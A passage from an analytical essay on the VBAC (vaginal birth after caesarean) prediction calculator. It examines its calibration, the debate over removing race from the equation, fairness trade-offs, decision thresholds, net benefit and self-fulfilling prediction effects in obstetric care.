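The average prediction for the whole sample was 66%, five points below the observed 71%. Nearly all of the error was among women with low and middling predictions. The 30 women with the lowest predictions had an average BMI of 37, and none had ever given birth vaginally. Most were also Latina and had had their first caesarean because labour stopped progressing. With so few women sharing so many unfavourable predictors, we cannot tell from the study which coefficient was wrong. The 95% confidence interval for their VBAC rate is 39% to 75%.

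BMI may contribute to miscalibration. The calculator lowers a woman's estimate as her BMI rises, but at UCLA 70% of women with a BMI of 30 or more had a VBAC, compared with 71% of the others. Few studies could check the highest BMIs separately. In the single-centre study *Does Maternal BMI Influence the Success of Trial of Labor After Cesarean?*, women with class III obesity (a BMI of 40 or more) made up 5.5% of those attempting labour.

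The calculator's developers included only women with one earlier caesarean. Goodman, Allshouse and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of a Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery Prediction Model Without Race and Ethnicity*, applied the 2021 version to 353 women with two. The AUC was 0.74, and they concluded that the model could be used for this group. But the AUC could be 0.74 even if all the predicted percentages were too high, as they would be if a second caesarean lowered every woman's chance by a similar amount. The VBAC rate was 71%, close to the 74% among women with one earlier caesarean. That is mildly reassuring, but women who attempt labour after two caesareans may be unusually good candidates, in which case the calculator would have predicted more than 71%. The women also came from the registry used to develop the calculator, so the study did not test it in new hospitals.

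### The VBAC calculator before and after 2021

The 2007 version asked whether a woman was Black or Hispanic. *Why Equitable Access to Vaginal Birth Requires Abolition of Race-Based Medicine* (Rubashkin, 2022) reports that women in either group had half the odds of VBAC that White women had in the data behind that version. Halving the odds lowers a 90% chance to 82% and a 70% chance to 54%. Kimani puts the usual reduction at 5 to 15 percentage points and gives an example of a slightly larger one, in which the same woman's predicted chance is 64.5% without race and 48.2% with it.

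Vyas and colleagues criticised this adjustment in 2019, and the MFMU Network replaced the equation two years later. Grobman and colleagues randomly split 11,687 women from the same registry into two halves. They excluded race and ethnicity, then used the first half to select the predictors that were statistically significant. These were age, height, weight before pregnancy, the reason for the earlier caesarean, the history of vaginal births, and chronic high blood pressure treated with medication. They checked the model on the second half and then applied it to all the women. The AUC was 0.75 (95% CI 0.74–0.77), the same as in 2007, and they describe the calibration as excellent.

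The unchanged AUC is weaker evidence than it looks. Taking a race term out of an equation does not change how two Black women or two White women rank relative to each other. It can change the ranking only between women from different groups, and the new predictors may make up for some of the discrimination lost there. An AUC of 0.75 is therefore possible whether the predicted percentages are right for every group or several points too high for one of them.

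### The argument for including race

Defenders of a race term can argue as follows:

1. The percentage a woman hears should match what happens to similar women who attempt labour.
2. In the registry, Black and Hispanic women had a VBAC less often than White women with the same age, BMI and birth history.
3. A model without race gives all these women the same percentage, so it will be too high for Black and Hispanic women and too low for White women.
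4. A developer who wants accurate percentages should therefore include race.

The same reasoning appears in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020), which concerns a score that American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The paper cites research in which including race or gender gave the best precision both within groups and overall. In obstetrics, an inflated estimate can also do harm, because it could lead a woman into a labour that ends in an unplanned caesarean, usually the riskiest of the three ways she could deliver.

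Critics mostly accept that the association existed but dispute what it measured. A caesarean in labour is partly a doctor's decision, and *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Cesarean Birth Trends in the United States* attributes the higher caesarean rates of Black women to structural racism and bias, including differences in how clinicians read the baby's heart trace. Two hospitals with identical patients can have VBAC rates of 80% and 72% because one operates more readily. The same gap could arise between White and Black women in a single hospital if its doctors operated more readily on Black women, and a model with a race term would accurately reproduce it. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) makes the general point that if unfair treatment affects the outcome, a perfect prediction will be calibrated and still contain the unfairness.

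A Black woman in that hospital does have a 72% chance, and hearing 80% would not make her doctors wait any longer. But that figure depends on the hospital, and a calculator that derives it from her race presents it as a fact about her. *Race, Risk, and the VBAC Calculator* (2026), an essay on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, distinguishes describing a disparity from interpreting it. A woman who understood that the gap came from local practice could look for another hospital, but she would have no reason to if she thought it came from her body.

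If the coefficient for race reflects how 19 academic centres treated women between 1999 and 2002, there is also a statistical reason not to expect it to hold at other hospitals or twenty years later. Premise 2 describes the registry, but premise 3 requires it to be true wherever clinicians use the tool.

The race category itself is another difficulty. UCSF Bixby Center's *How the vaginal birth after cesarean section calculator "automates" racism* describes a patient of mixed Latinx and White heritage whose clinician encouraged her to identify as White for the calculation. In Kimani's example, that choice would raise the prediction by 16 points. Statistical association alone did not decide which predictors the calculator used. Kimani reports Vyas's point that the researchers who built and tested the tool had identified marital status and insurance as relevant too, but the calculator used neither.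 This complicates a possible defence of including race, that crude social categories often predict outcomes and that insurance status is no more biological than race.

Finally, critics object to how low scores affect counselling. In *Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*, written for New York City's health department, Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues argue that the penalty encouraged clinicians to recommend fewer trials of labour to Black and Hispanic women. Interviews in *Automating Racism* explore how this happened in consultations. Rubashkin cites an analysis in which these women were more likely than White women to prefer a VBAC (75% of Black and 54% of Hispanic women, against 43% of White women).

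It is less clear how much steering harmed their health. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found more severe illness after planned repeat caesarean than after VBAC among Black and Latinx women, but not among White women. That comparison leaves out failed trials of labour, and Black women with an unplanned caesarean had the highest estimated risk of all. Defenders can fairly say that clinics should stop using scores to refuse women, whichever predictors the scores include, but a clinic that intends to use scores only for information still needs them to be accurate.

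### How VBAC rates differ between groups

Premise 2 can be checked against newer data. Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, report national success rates among women who attempted labour after the revision. Foley and colleagues give rates for one American health system, and the UCLA study provides a third set:

| Share of trials of labour ending in VBAC | Black | Hispanic | White |
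|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after the revision (Hikade and colleagues) | 67.0% | 75.0% | 77.2% |
| One health system, 2017–2024 (Foley and colleagues) | 65.6% | 77.2% | 75.1% |
| UCLA, 2007–2015 (Maykin and colleagues) | 61.3% | 69.9% | 73.4% |

(Foley and colleagues recorded race and ethnicity separately, so some women may count in two columns.)

Halving the odds of VBAC for White women in the national data would give a rate of 63%. The actual rate for Hispanic women was 12 points higher than that, and only about two points below the rate for White women. These crude rates are not adjusted for BMI or birth history, but they make a large penalty for Hispanic ethnicity hard to defend.

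Evidence from a mostly Latina hospital in East Los Angeles is stronger still. *Applying a Prediction Model for Vaginal Birth after Cesarean* (2020) followed 567 Latinas who attempted labour there, and 84% had a VBAC even though their average BMI was 33.7. The researchers used the network's older admission calculator, which also lowered the predicted chance of VBAC for Latina women. Of the 95 women it gave less than a 35% chance, 65% had a VBAC. Rescoring everyone as non-Latina raised 141 women's predictions above 65%, but the predictions were still too low overall, so the ethnicity adjustment explained only part of the error. The study excluded women who asked to stop labour and have a caesarean, which would have raised the success rate somewhat.

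Black women's rate, by contrast, is lower than the White rate in all three rows, by about 10 points nationally. Factors that the 2021 calculator already includes, such as weight and treated high blood pressure, may explain some of that gap. If they explain all of it, the race-free percentages are right for Black women, but if they explain only half, the percentages are probably several points too high. Finding out how accurate they are requires comparing predicted and observed rates among Black women.

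### Comparisons of the two versions

Nittur, Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of a new calculator for predicting success of vaginal birth*, come closest to making that comparison. Of 225 women who attempted labour at an academic centre in California between 2018 and 2020, 83 were Black or Hispanic, and 76% of those 83 had a VBAC. Their average predicted chance was 60% with the 2007 version, an O/E of 1.27 (interval roughly 1.12 to 1.43), and 69% with the 2021 version, an O/E of 1.10 (roughly 0.98 to 1.24). The old predictions were clearly too low for these women, and the new ones may be about right or still slightly low. But the figures combine two groups whose national success rates differ by eight points, so the predictions could be too low for Hispanic women and accurate, or even too high, for Black women.

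In *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, Adjei, McMillan and colleagues (2023) studied 910 women at an urban hospital and separated the results by race and ethnicity. The VBAC rate ranged from 61% among Black women to 81% among Asian women. Among women who had a VBAC, the 2007 calculator gave most Black and Hispanic women a predicted chance between 35% and 65%, and most other women a chance above 65%. The 2021 calculator gave most women in every group a chance above 65%. Adjei and colleagues conclude that the 2007 calculator underestimated the chances of Black and Hispanic women.

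Their comparison does not support that conclusion. Checking calibration means taking women with a given prediction and counting how many had a VBAC, whereas this analysis takes women who had a VBAC and looks back at their predictions. A Black woman with a prediction of 60% was in the "35% to 65%" band, and the success rate among Black women in this hospital was almost exactly 60%, so a prediction in that band was not necessarily too low. The old calculator's predictions may well have been too low for Black women, but these figures do not establish that, or rule out that the new calculator's predictions are too high.

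Syed and colleagues, who had found the 2021 percentages closer to the observed rates at their community hospital, also reported that more Black women had low predictions under the old version than under the new one. However, only about 37 of the 457 women (8.1%) were Black. If three-quarters of them had a VBAC and the calculator predicted exactly that number, the O/E would be 1, but its 95% interval, by the precision formula for whole samples, would run from about 0.83 to 1.20. An average prediction of 75% would then be compatible with true rates from about 62% to 90%. The dispute is about a penalty of 5 to 15 points, and a sample of 37 women is too small to detect an error of that size reliably.

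The UCLA study had the same weakness. Maykin and colleagues found no association between ethnicity and VBAC, but their sample included only 31 Black women, for whom the odds ratio was 0.64 with an interval from 0.31 to 1.32. This interval is compatible with Black women having half the odds of VBAC, as in the 2007 equation, and with no difference.

A researcher would need data on nearly 800 Black women to estimate O/E to within about 5%, assuming the national success rate for Black women (67%). The hospital that Syed and colleagues studied would take more than 60 years to see that many, but large hospital networks could make the estimate now by pooling their records. In their evaluation plan, Bervell and colleagues recommend recording self-identified race and comparing VBAC rates, attempts at labour and women's experience of birth before and after a hospital switches calculators. If the same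 records included the predicted percentage, researchers could also test calibration in each racial group without using race as an input to the model.

### Whether the race-free version still disadvantages Black women

*Race-Neutral Risk Calculator Still Disadvantages Black Patients*, by McNealey, Steimle and Garcia, found that the revision made matters worse. The study used both versions to score 451 women at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, 84.7% of them Black, and treated a prediction of 60% or more as a recommendation for labour. The old version recommended labour for 282 women and the new one for 172. The recommendation changed from labour to caesarean for 118 women and from caesarean to labour for eight.

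McNealey and colleagues' counts are very hard to reconcile with the other results. Dropping a term that halved a Black woman's odds ought to raise her score unless something else in the equation lowers it, and Syed and colleagues and Nittur and colleagues both found higher scores with the new version. Treated chronic high blood pressure could lower some women's scores, but probably not those of 118 out of 282. The counts would match the other studies if the labels of the two versions had been swapped in the analysis, but nothing published confirms that. McNealey and colleagues also report no birth outcomes. Even if their counts are right, they show only that the new version gave lower scores, and a lower score is unfair to a woman only if it is wrong or if someone uses it to refuse her a trial of labour.

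Rubashkin's case against the new version doesn't depend on those counts. He argues that racism affects both weight and blood pressure, so a calculator that includes them may still give low scores disproportionately to Black and Hispanic women while making their chances look like a personal matter. This is a plausible explanation of why the scores differ, but it does not show that the percentages are inaccurate, because a risk factor with an unjust cause can still change how a labour goes. Treated high blood pressure may not do so everywhere, since Adjei and colleagues found that it was not a significant predictor in their hospital.

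Rubashkin also points out that the calculator treats every earlier caesarean as medically necessary, although Black and Hispanic women may more often have had unnecessary ones. A woman whose first caesarean was unnecessary should have a better chance of vaginal birth than its recorded reason suggests. Among women with the same recorded reason, the race-free calculator's estimates would then tend to be too low for Black women, which is testable and the opposite of what premise 3 implies. Both effects could exist and partly cancel.

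### Attempts at labour after the revision

Removing the penalty might have led more Black and Hispanic women to attempt labour if low scores had been discouraging them, but something else was probably responsible for the rise that Foley and colleagues found. In their health system, the share of Black women attempting labour rose from 46.7% in the three years to January 2020 to 59.0% in the three years after the revision. The share of White women, whom the old calculator had never penalised, also rose by about 12 points, from 27.9% to 40.0%.

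*Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* found that the national share of women with an earlier caesarean who gave birth vaginally had already risen from 10.0% in 2011 to 14.7% in 2021. In any simple comparison of the years before and after 2021, part of that trend would look like an effect of the new calculator.

Hikade and colleagues used an interrupted time series to avoid this. The method estimates the trend before a change, extends it forward, and tests whether later figures depart from it. They found no departure in attempts or VBACs, either nationally or among Hispanic, Asian, Black and White women separately. The rate ratios were between 0.99 and 1.04, where 1 means no change, and every confidence interval included 1.

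This is the best evidence on the revision's effect on national rates, and it suggests that any effect was small. It does not show that the old penalty was harmless, because many clinicians may never have used the calculator and others may have been slow to change versions. *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment* reports that NewYork-Presbyterian, which has about 25,000 births a year, began a programme in 2022 that surveyed its clinicians on whether they knew about the revision. A penalty that changed the decisions of a few thousand women would also be hard to see in national totals. The study compares rates over time, so it does not test whether either version's percentages are accurate.

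### Why calibrated scores can have unequal error rates

Error rates are some of the most striking evidence against the 2007 calculator. Bervell and colleagues cite Faulkner and colleagues' review of 302 trials of labour. Among women who went on to have a VBAC, a calculation that included race would have given an unfavourable score to 44.6% of Hispanic women and 43.9% of Black women. Leaving race out would have reduced these figures to 9.5% and 12.1%.

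A calibrated calculator generally cannot have the same error rate in every group, although equal error rates may seem a natural requirement of fairness. Suppose a calculator gives every woman either a 50% or an 80% chance of a favourable outcome, and both numbers are exactly right in two groups of 100 women each. In group A, 80 women have the high score, and in group B, 40 do. If a clinic treats anything below 60% as unfavourable, it misclassifies 10 of the 74 women in group A who go on to have the favourable outcome (14%), and 30 of the 62 in group B (48%).

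| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a score of 80% | 80 | 40 |
| VBACs among them | 64 | 32 |
| Women with a score of 50% | 20 | 60 |
| VBACs among them | 10 | 30 |
| VBACs with an unfavourable score | 10 of 74 (14%) | 30 of 62 (48%) |
| Unplanned caesareans with a favourable score | 16 of 26 (62%) | 8 of 38 (21%) |

Every woman received a correct percentage, but a woman in group B who would have had a VBAC is more than three times as likely to have an unfavourable score as a woman in group A who would also have had one. The opposite error occurs mainly in group A, where most women who have an unplanned caesarean had been told their chances of a VBAC were good.

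The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let r be the share of a group who have a VBAC, v the share of favourable scores that end in VBAC, m the share of VBACs with an unfavourable score, and f the share of unplanned caesareans with a favourable score. Counting the women with favourable scores in two ways gives

f = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).

In the example, v is 0.8 in both groups, but r is 0.74 in one and 0.62 in the other. If m were also the same in both, f would have to differ. The only exceptions are a score that is never wrong when favourable and a score that is never favourable for anyone who has a VBAC.

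This result became well known through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) recounts that critics showed the score produced many more false positives for Black defendants than for White ones, and its makers replied that a given prediction was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, which was possible because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed (51% and 39% in the data used by *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020)). That paper describes a procedure for producing calibrated scores whose yes-or-no summaries have equal error rates, but this requires changing the original scores.

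*Closing the Gap in High-Risk Pregnancy Care* (2023) reports the same pattern in a model that predicts pregnancy complications. The model caught 36.6% of complications among Black women and 27.1% among White women. Complications were also far more common among the Black women (44.0% against 24.6%), so even a calibrated model would be expected to catch a different share in each group. The researchers knew the race of only about 53% of the people in their data, which makes the exact figures uncertain.

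For counselling, calibration within groups is the more important test, because a woman will act on the percentage she is given. Equalising the error rates in the example by raising group B's scores would mean telling women with a 50% chance that their chance was higher. The error rates of 14% and 48% also arise only because the clinic used a cut-off of 60%. If it gave each woman her percentage and left the choice to her, no score would count as unfavourable. The figures from Faulkner and colleagues are therefore best read as showing how many women a cut-off could have turned away, which depends on the clinic's rule as well as the calculator.

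## Why an accurate prediction may not improve a decision

Suppose a midwife correctly tells a woman that her chance of VBAC is 55%. Whether she should attempt labour still depends on how she values the possible births. Give VBAC a value of 1 and an unplanned caesarean a value of 0, and let u be the value she places on a planned repeat caesarean. If her chance of VBAC is p, the average value of attempting labour is

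p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

so she should attempt labour if p is greater than u. This makes u her decision threshold. At 55%, a woman with u = 0.6 should choose surgery and a woman with u = 0.4 should choose labour, although both have the same chance and the same accurate information.

A clinician could find u by asking a woman how high her chance of VBAC would have to be for her to prefer labour. A woman who dreads an emergency operation might answer 80%, while one who wants to avoid repeated surgery because she plans to have several more children might answer 30%.

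Even a perfect prediction helps only some women. Suppose again that a flawless model gives half of all women a 60% chance and the other half 88%, and that without it every woman would assume the average, 74%. The model can then improve decisions only for women whose thresholds lie between 60% and 88%. A woman with a threshold of 50% attempts labour whichever figure she hears, and one with a threshold of 90% always chooses surgery. A woman with a threshold of 70% would have attempted labour without the model, but switching to surgery if she hears 60% gains her 0.1 on her own scale.

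By the same reasoning, a prediction error matters only if it changes the woman's choice. Suppose her true chance is 55% and the tool predicts 65%. If her threshold is 60%, she wrongly chooses labour and loses 0.05. If it is 30%, she would choose labour at either figure, so she loses nothing.

The scale assumes that an unplanned caesarean is the worst of the three births, but some women would rather attempt a vaginal birth and fail than not attempt one. They would make the attempt whatever chance of success the calculator gave, so its prediction cannot help them choose. Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2023), in *Patient-Led Approaches to a Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery Calculator*, suggest that patients with a strong intention to have a vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) may care little about the number.

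### Where the 60% and 70% cut-offs come from

If thresholds differ this much, no single cut-off can suit everyone, but guidelines still quote cut-offs. In *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* (2017), the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) states that women with at least a 60–70% chance of vaginal birth after cesarean have no more complications if they attempt labour than if they have planned surgery, and that women with a chance below 60% have more. ACOG adds that there is no agreed dividing line, that a chance below 70% does not rule out labour, and that the decision is "preference-sensitive". ACOG has since issued a newer edition, which it reaffirmed in 2024, according to CRICO.

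The main evidence comes from the MFMU Network. Grobman, Lai and colleagues (2009), in *Can a prediction model for vaginal birth after cesarean also predict...*, grouped women with one earlier caesarean by their predicted chance of VBAC. Within each group they compared women who attempted labour with women who had planned surgery:

| Predicted chance of VBAC | Relative risk of maternal complications with labour (95% CI) |
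|---|---|
| Below 70% | 2.2 (1.5–3.1) |
| 70% or more | 0.8 (0.5–1.2) |

The results for babies were similar. Complications were less frequent at higher predicted chances among women who attempted labour, but not among those who had planned surgery.

A crossing point somewhere is to be expected, because the risk of a trial of labour is a weighted average of the risks of its two endings. Write r₁ for the risk of complications with VBAC, r₂ for the risk with an unplanned caesarean and r₃ for the risk with a planned one. Labour and surgery are equally risky when

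p = (r₂ − r₃) / (r₂ − r₁).

With invented risks of 3%, 15% and 7%, the crossing point is 8/12, or 67%. This is the decision threshold for a woman who wants only to avoid complications in this birth and minds all of them equally. If planned surgery carried a risk of 9% instead of 7%, the crossing point would fall to 50%, so hospitals with different complication rates will probably need different cut-offs.

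The 2009 study does not locate the crossing point precisely. The 70% line is a boundary between two groups, and the relative risk of 2.2 is an average over everyone below it. A woman at 68% may face much the same risk either way, while a woman at 35% may face far more than double. According to the medical news site MDedge, the study also counted minor complications. The women were not randomly assigned to labour or surgery. Barnea and colleagues note that ethical and practical obstacles have prevented randomised trials, which leaves all such comparisons open to confounding.

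A cut-off derived from the 2009 scores may also be unsuitable for clinics that now use the revised calculator, because those scores must have come from the version that included race. A Black woman with a score of 60% on that version has odds of 1.5 to 1. Removing a term that halved her odds would double them to 3 to 1, a score of 75%, although other changes to the equation will alter this figure.

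The origin of the 60% cut-off is less clear. ACOG cites the 2009 study for it, but that study's main result concerns 70%, so the 60% figure may come from a finer breakdown of the same data. Foley and colleagues write that the network found a doubling of complications below 60%, which appears to be the 70% result reported with the wrong cut-off.

Later research gives 60% some independent support. *Maternal and neonatal outcomes of trial of labor compared with elective cesarean* (2022) followed 835 women at one academic centre and divided them at 60%:

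| Predicted chance of VBAC | Serious maternal complications, labour | Serious maternal complications, planned surgery | Adjusted odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 16.4% | 4.2% | 4.60 (1.48–14.35) |
| 60% or more | 6.4% | 11% | 0.47 (0.25–0.89) |

In this table, planned surgery was more than twice as dangerous for women with good chances of VBAC as for women with poor ones, which is hard to explain biologically. In the 2009 study, the risk of planned surgery did not vary significantly with the predicted chance of VBAC. Some women with good chances may have had surgery because they were already unwell, or the difference may be random. Either explanation would make labour look safer, relative to surgery, than it is for women with good chances. The table also uses a chosen cutoff of 60%, so it cannot show that 60% is a better cutoff than 50% or 65%.

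Other ways of weighing the options give other cut-offs. MDedge describes an analysis that included the effects of the first choice on a woman's later pregnancies, and in which labour was cost-effective at a chance of VBAC as low as 43%. NEJM Journal Watch, a commentary service for doctors, suggests that planned surgery may be safer when the chance is about 40%, and that labour may be the best plan from 60%. The University of North Carolina's *TOLAC Counseling Algorithm* (2016) also uses 40%, but only to decide which women should see an obstetrician before attempting labour. A cut-off for arranging a conversation needs much less justification than one for refusing a trial of labour.

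### Net benefit

AUC and calibration do not measure whether a tool leads to better choices. Net benefit attempts this for a chosen threshold t. Suppose that every woman with a prediction of at least t attempts labour and every other woman has planned surgery. Of n women, let TP (true positives) be the number at or above the threshold who have a VBAC, and FP (false positives) the number at or above it who have an unplanned caesarean. Then

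net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The weight t/(1 − t) follows from the decision rule. For a woman whose threshold is t, a VBAC is better than planned surgery by 1 − t, and an unplanned caesarean is worse than planned surgery by t. Each false positive (an unplanned caesarean) therefore cancels t/(1 − t) true positives (VBACs), which is one at a threshold of 50% and four at 80%.

The validation of the 2007 calculator in Addis Ababa provides enough detail for a worked example. Of its 268 women, 230 had a predicted chance of at least 70%, and 168 of those had a VBAC while 62 had an unplanned caesarean. At a threshold of 70%, the net benefit is

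168/268 − (62/268) × 0.7/0.3 = 0.627 − 0.540 = 0.087.

This figure means little unless we compare it with rules that need no calculator. Planned surgery for everyone scores 0 because it produces no true or false positives. Labour for everyone scores 186/268 − (82/268) × 0.7/0.3 = −0.020. The calculator scores higher than both, and its advantage over planned surgery for everyone is equivalent to about nine VBACs and no unplanned caesareans per 100 women.

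| Threshold | Calculator | Labour for everyone | Surgery for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.261 | 0.235 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.087 | −0.020 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.104 | −0.530 | 0 |

So a badly calibrated tool can still be better than no tool, although this calculator would have done better with accurate percentages. Only half of the 72 women with predictions between 70% and 80% had a VBAC, so a woman in that band with a 70% threshold should have chosen surgery. Moving the whole band to surgery raises the net benefit at 70% from 0.087 to 0.266. The table shows a sign of this error, since the calculator's net benefit is higher at 80% than at 70%. Apart from chance variation, the net benefit of a perfectly calibrated model never rises as the threshold increases.

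### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for the model and one for each simple rule. Massalha and colleagues drew one for their model of vaginal birth when the baby is growing poorly. The model did better than labour for everyone only from a threshold of about 55%:

| Threshold | Labour for everyone (from the 79.2% vaginal birth rate) | Model's reported gain over labour for everyone |
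|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.020 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.079 |
| 80% | −0.04 | 0.390 |

The last gain overstates the model's benefit because it is measured against labour for everyone, which scores below zero at 80%. Surgery for everyone is the better comparison there, and the model's gain over it is about 0.35.

The model is of little use to women who would accept labour with a chance of vaginal birth below 55%, because it gives few women a prediction that low. A woman who would accept a 40% chance, for example, can attempt labour without consulting a calculator. Many women with no earlier caesarean may well accept a chance that low, but the study did not measure their preferences.

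The horizontal axis of a decision curve shows thresholds, in this case the minimum chance a woman would want before attempting labour. Massalha and colleagues' curve therefore supports the claim that the model may be useful to women whose threshold is at least 55%. They instead suggest that it may be useful for a patient whose predicted chance is between 55% and 70%. But a woman with a threshold of 75% is within the useful range even if her predicted chance is 90%, and a woman with a threshold of 30% is outside it even if her predicted chance is 60%.

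The curve also comes from the same 477 women whose data Massalha and colleagues used to build the model, all of whom attempted labour. At the centre, 1,033 of the 1,615 pregnancies with this diagnosis included an attempt at vaginal birth, and the curve includes no data on the other 582.

Differences in values are harder to deal with, because every point on the curve assumes that all the women share one threshold, whereas a clinic sees women with thresholds as different as 30% and 80%. Averaging net benefit across thresholds does not solve this, because one unit of net benefit is worth 1 − t on a woman's own scale from 0 to 1, where t is her threshold. In the Addis Ababa example, a net benefit of 0.261 at a threshold of 60% is worth 0.10 to each woman on average, while a net benefit of 0.104 at 80% is worth only 0.02. Adding up such gains across women also assumes that the difference between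 a VBAC and an unplanned caesarean matters equally to all of them. A researcher could ask women for their thresholds and report the results for several typical groups, which would at least show who stands to gain.

Net benefit also reflects only whether a labour ends in a VBAC or an unplanned caesarean. A uterine rupture that leads to an emergency caesarean counts as one false positive, the same as an uncomplicated caesarean after a slow labour.

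### Predictions that make themselves come true

All these calculations assume that showing the score does not change what happens in labour. It might, because the people who see the score also decide when to operate.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses radiotherapy for people dying of cancer as its main example. To spare patients unnecessary side effects, a hospital builds a model of six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst predictions, so they no longer receive the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. They now die sooner, as the model predicted. This harm widens the survival gap between the two groups, which raises the model's AUC.

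Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment, and harmful if using it worsens outcomes for some group. They prove that a model can be both, even with one yes-or-no predictor and one treatment. In their simulations, some models were both without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The conditions for harm do not depend on how well the model performed on the original data, so a good external validation does not rule out harm.

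### A thought experiment on a labour ward

In a hypothetical hospital, 1,000 women attempt labour after a caesarean each year. A calculator developed elsewhere gives 500 of them an 80% chance of vaginal birth and the other 500 a 50% chance. Before the hospital adopts the calculator, the true rates in these groups are 80% and 65%, because the staff are patient with slow labours. The calculator therefore underestimates the second group's chance by 15 percentage points.

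The hospital adopts the calculator without checking it. Staff read a score of 50% as a sign that the labour will probably fail, and when progress slows they recommend a caesarean sooner than before. The VBAC rate among low-scoring women falls to 50%, while nothing changes for other women.

| | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| VBACs, score of 80% | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| VBACs, score of 50% | 325 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
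| Unplanned caesareans | 275 | 350 |
| Observed/expected caesareans | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.66 |

An auditor who looked only at the second column would find perfect calibration at both scores. Comparing the two columns would be even more misleading, because both measures have improved even though 75 more women a year have an unplanned caesarean. If the staff's earlier patience was safe, as assumed in this example, those women have gained nothing from the operation.

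Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it begins to guide treatment, it has changed no group's outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or changing it made no difference to the patients affected. The calculator therefore had to be wrong for this hospital at the start. If the hospital had first tested the calculator on its own births, it would have found the 15-point error and could have corrected it.

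That theorem, which seems to count against any tool that stays calibrated, applies less directly to counselling. It concerns a model that predicts what happens to everyone under whatever treatment they receive, whereas a VBAC calculator predicts what happens to women who attempt labour. Suppose the calculator helps women match their choice to their values, and staff manage every labour exactly as before. If the women who switch are otherwise typical of those with the same score, the calculator stays calibrated among women in labour even though it has done some good. In obstetrics, the danger comes mainly from scores that affect how staff manage a labour once it has begun.

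### When a helpful tool appears to fail

The reverse is also possible. A calculator might correctly give half of 1,000 induced women a 40% risk of caesarean and the other half a 15% risk. If the hospital then assigned an experienced midwife to each high-risk woman, that group's caesarean rate might fall to 25%.

| | Before adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Caesareans, predicted risk of 40% | 200 of 500 | 125 of 500 |
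| Caesareans, predicted risk of 15% | 75 of 500 | 75 of 500 |
| Observed/expected caesareans | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Here the tool has made its own predictions look inaccurate by preventing 75 caesareans. A hospital that monitored only the accuracy statistics might withdraw it. Recalibration, the usual remedy for a drop in O/E, could also do harm. The recalibrated tool would show a risk of 25% for the same women, staff might decide that these women no longer needed the extra midwife, and the risk would return to 40%.

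Van Amsterdam and colleagues provide a table that distinguishes the two cases by whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether everyone or no one received the treatment before the tool was introduced, and whether the AUC then rose or fell. In the first example, the outcome (VBAC) is good, everyone received the treatment (patience), and the AUC rose, so the table classes the tool's use as harmful. In the second, the outcome is bad, no one had the extra midwife, and the AUC fell, so the table classes it as beneficial. The table is valid only under the simple conditions of the proof. One of these is a uniform policy beforehand, which no real labour ward has, because slow labours are not all treated alike.

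A hospital therefore has to monitor care and outcomes as well as predictions. In the first example, tracking how long staff waited before each caesarean, or the rates of unplanned caesarean and of complications, in each score band would have exposed the problem within months. These comparisons can mislead, because practice also changes for other reasons. Caesareans after induction became less common in the years after the ARRIVE trial, and a hospital that had adopted a calculator in 2018 could easily have attributed the drop to the calculator.

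### Validating a tool already in use

The same problem affects most recent validations of the VBAC calculator, which clinicians have had since 2007. If a researcher compares its predictions with births from 2020, the predictions may have influenced those births.

Using the score can distort its validation in either direction. If staff give up sooner on labour in women with low scores, the predictions will look more accurate. If doctors discourage women with low scores from attempting labour, those who attempt it anyway may have some unrecorded advantage, which would make the low predictions look too low. This kind of selection could partly explain why the 30 women at UCLA with predictions below 35% had a VBAC rate of 57%.

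Scores can also affect whether labour is induced. After one American centre added the calculator to its counselling, inductions among women with a predicted chance below 60% fell from 17% to 5%, according to *Quality Initiative to Reduce Failed Trial of Labor after Cesarean* (2022). Induced labours end in VBAC less often than spontaneous ones, so the low-scoring women who still laboured there probably had a better chance than predicted.

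It is sometimes clear which way a self-fulfilling effect would distort a comparison. Syed and colleagues found that the 2021 calculator agreed better than the 2007 version with births between 2019 and 2022. For births before the revision, staff could have seen only the old scores, so any self-fulfilling effect would have moved outcomes closer to the old predictions. It therefore cannot explain why the new predictions fitted better.

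The simplest safeguard for a new tool is to test it before staff or patients see its scores. A hospital can calculate the scores for a year, keep them hidden, and then compare them with the delivery outcomes. Scores can no longer be hidden this way once anyone can open the calculator on a phone. Researchers can still look for hospitals that do not use it, or record for each woman whether a clinician calculated a score and what happened next. Both approaches are less reliable, because clinicians who calculate scores may differ in other ways from those who do not.

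### Predicting both options and randomising access

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend two remedies, one of which is to build models that predict the outcome under each treatment a patient could have. For a woman with an earlier caesarean, such a tool would show both her risks if she attempted labour and her risks with a planned caesarean.

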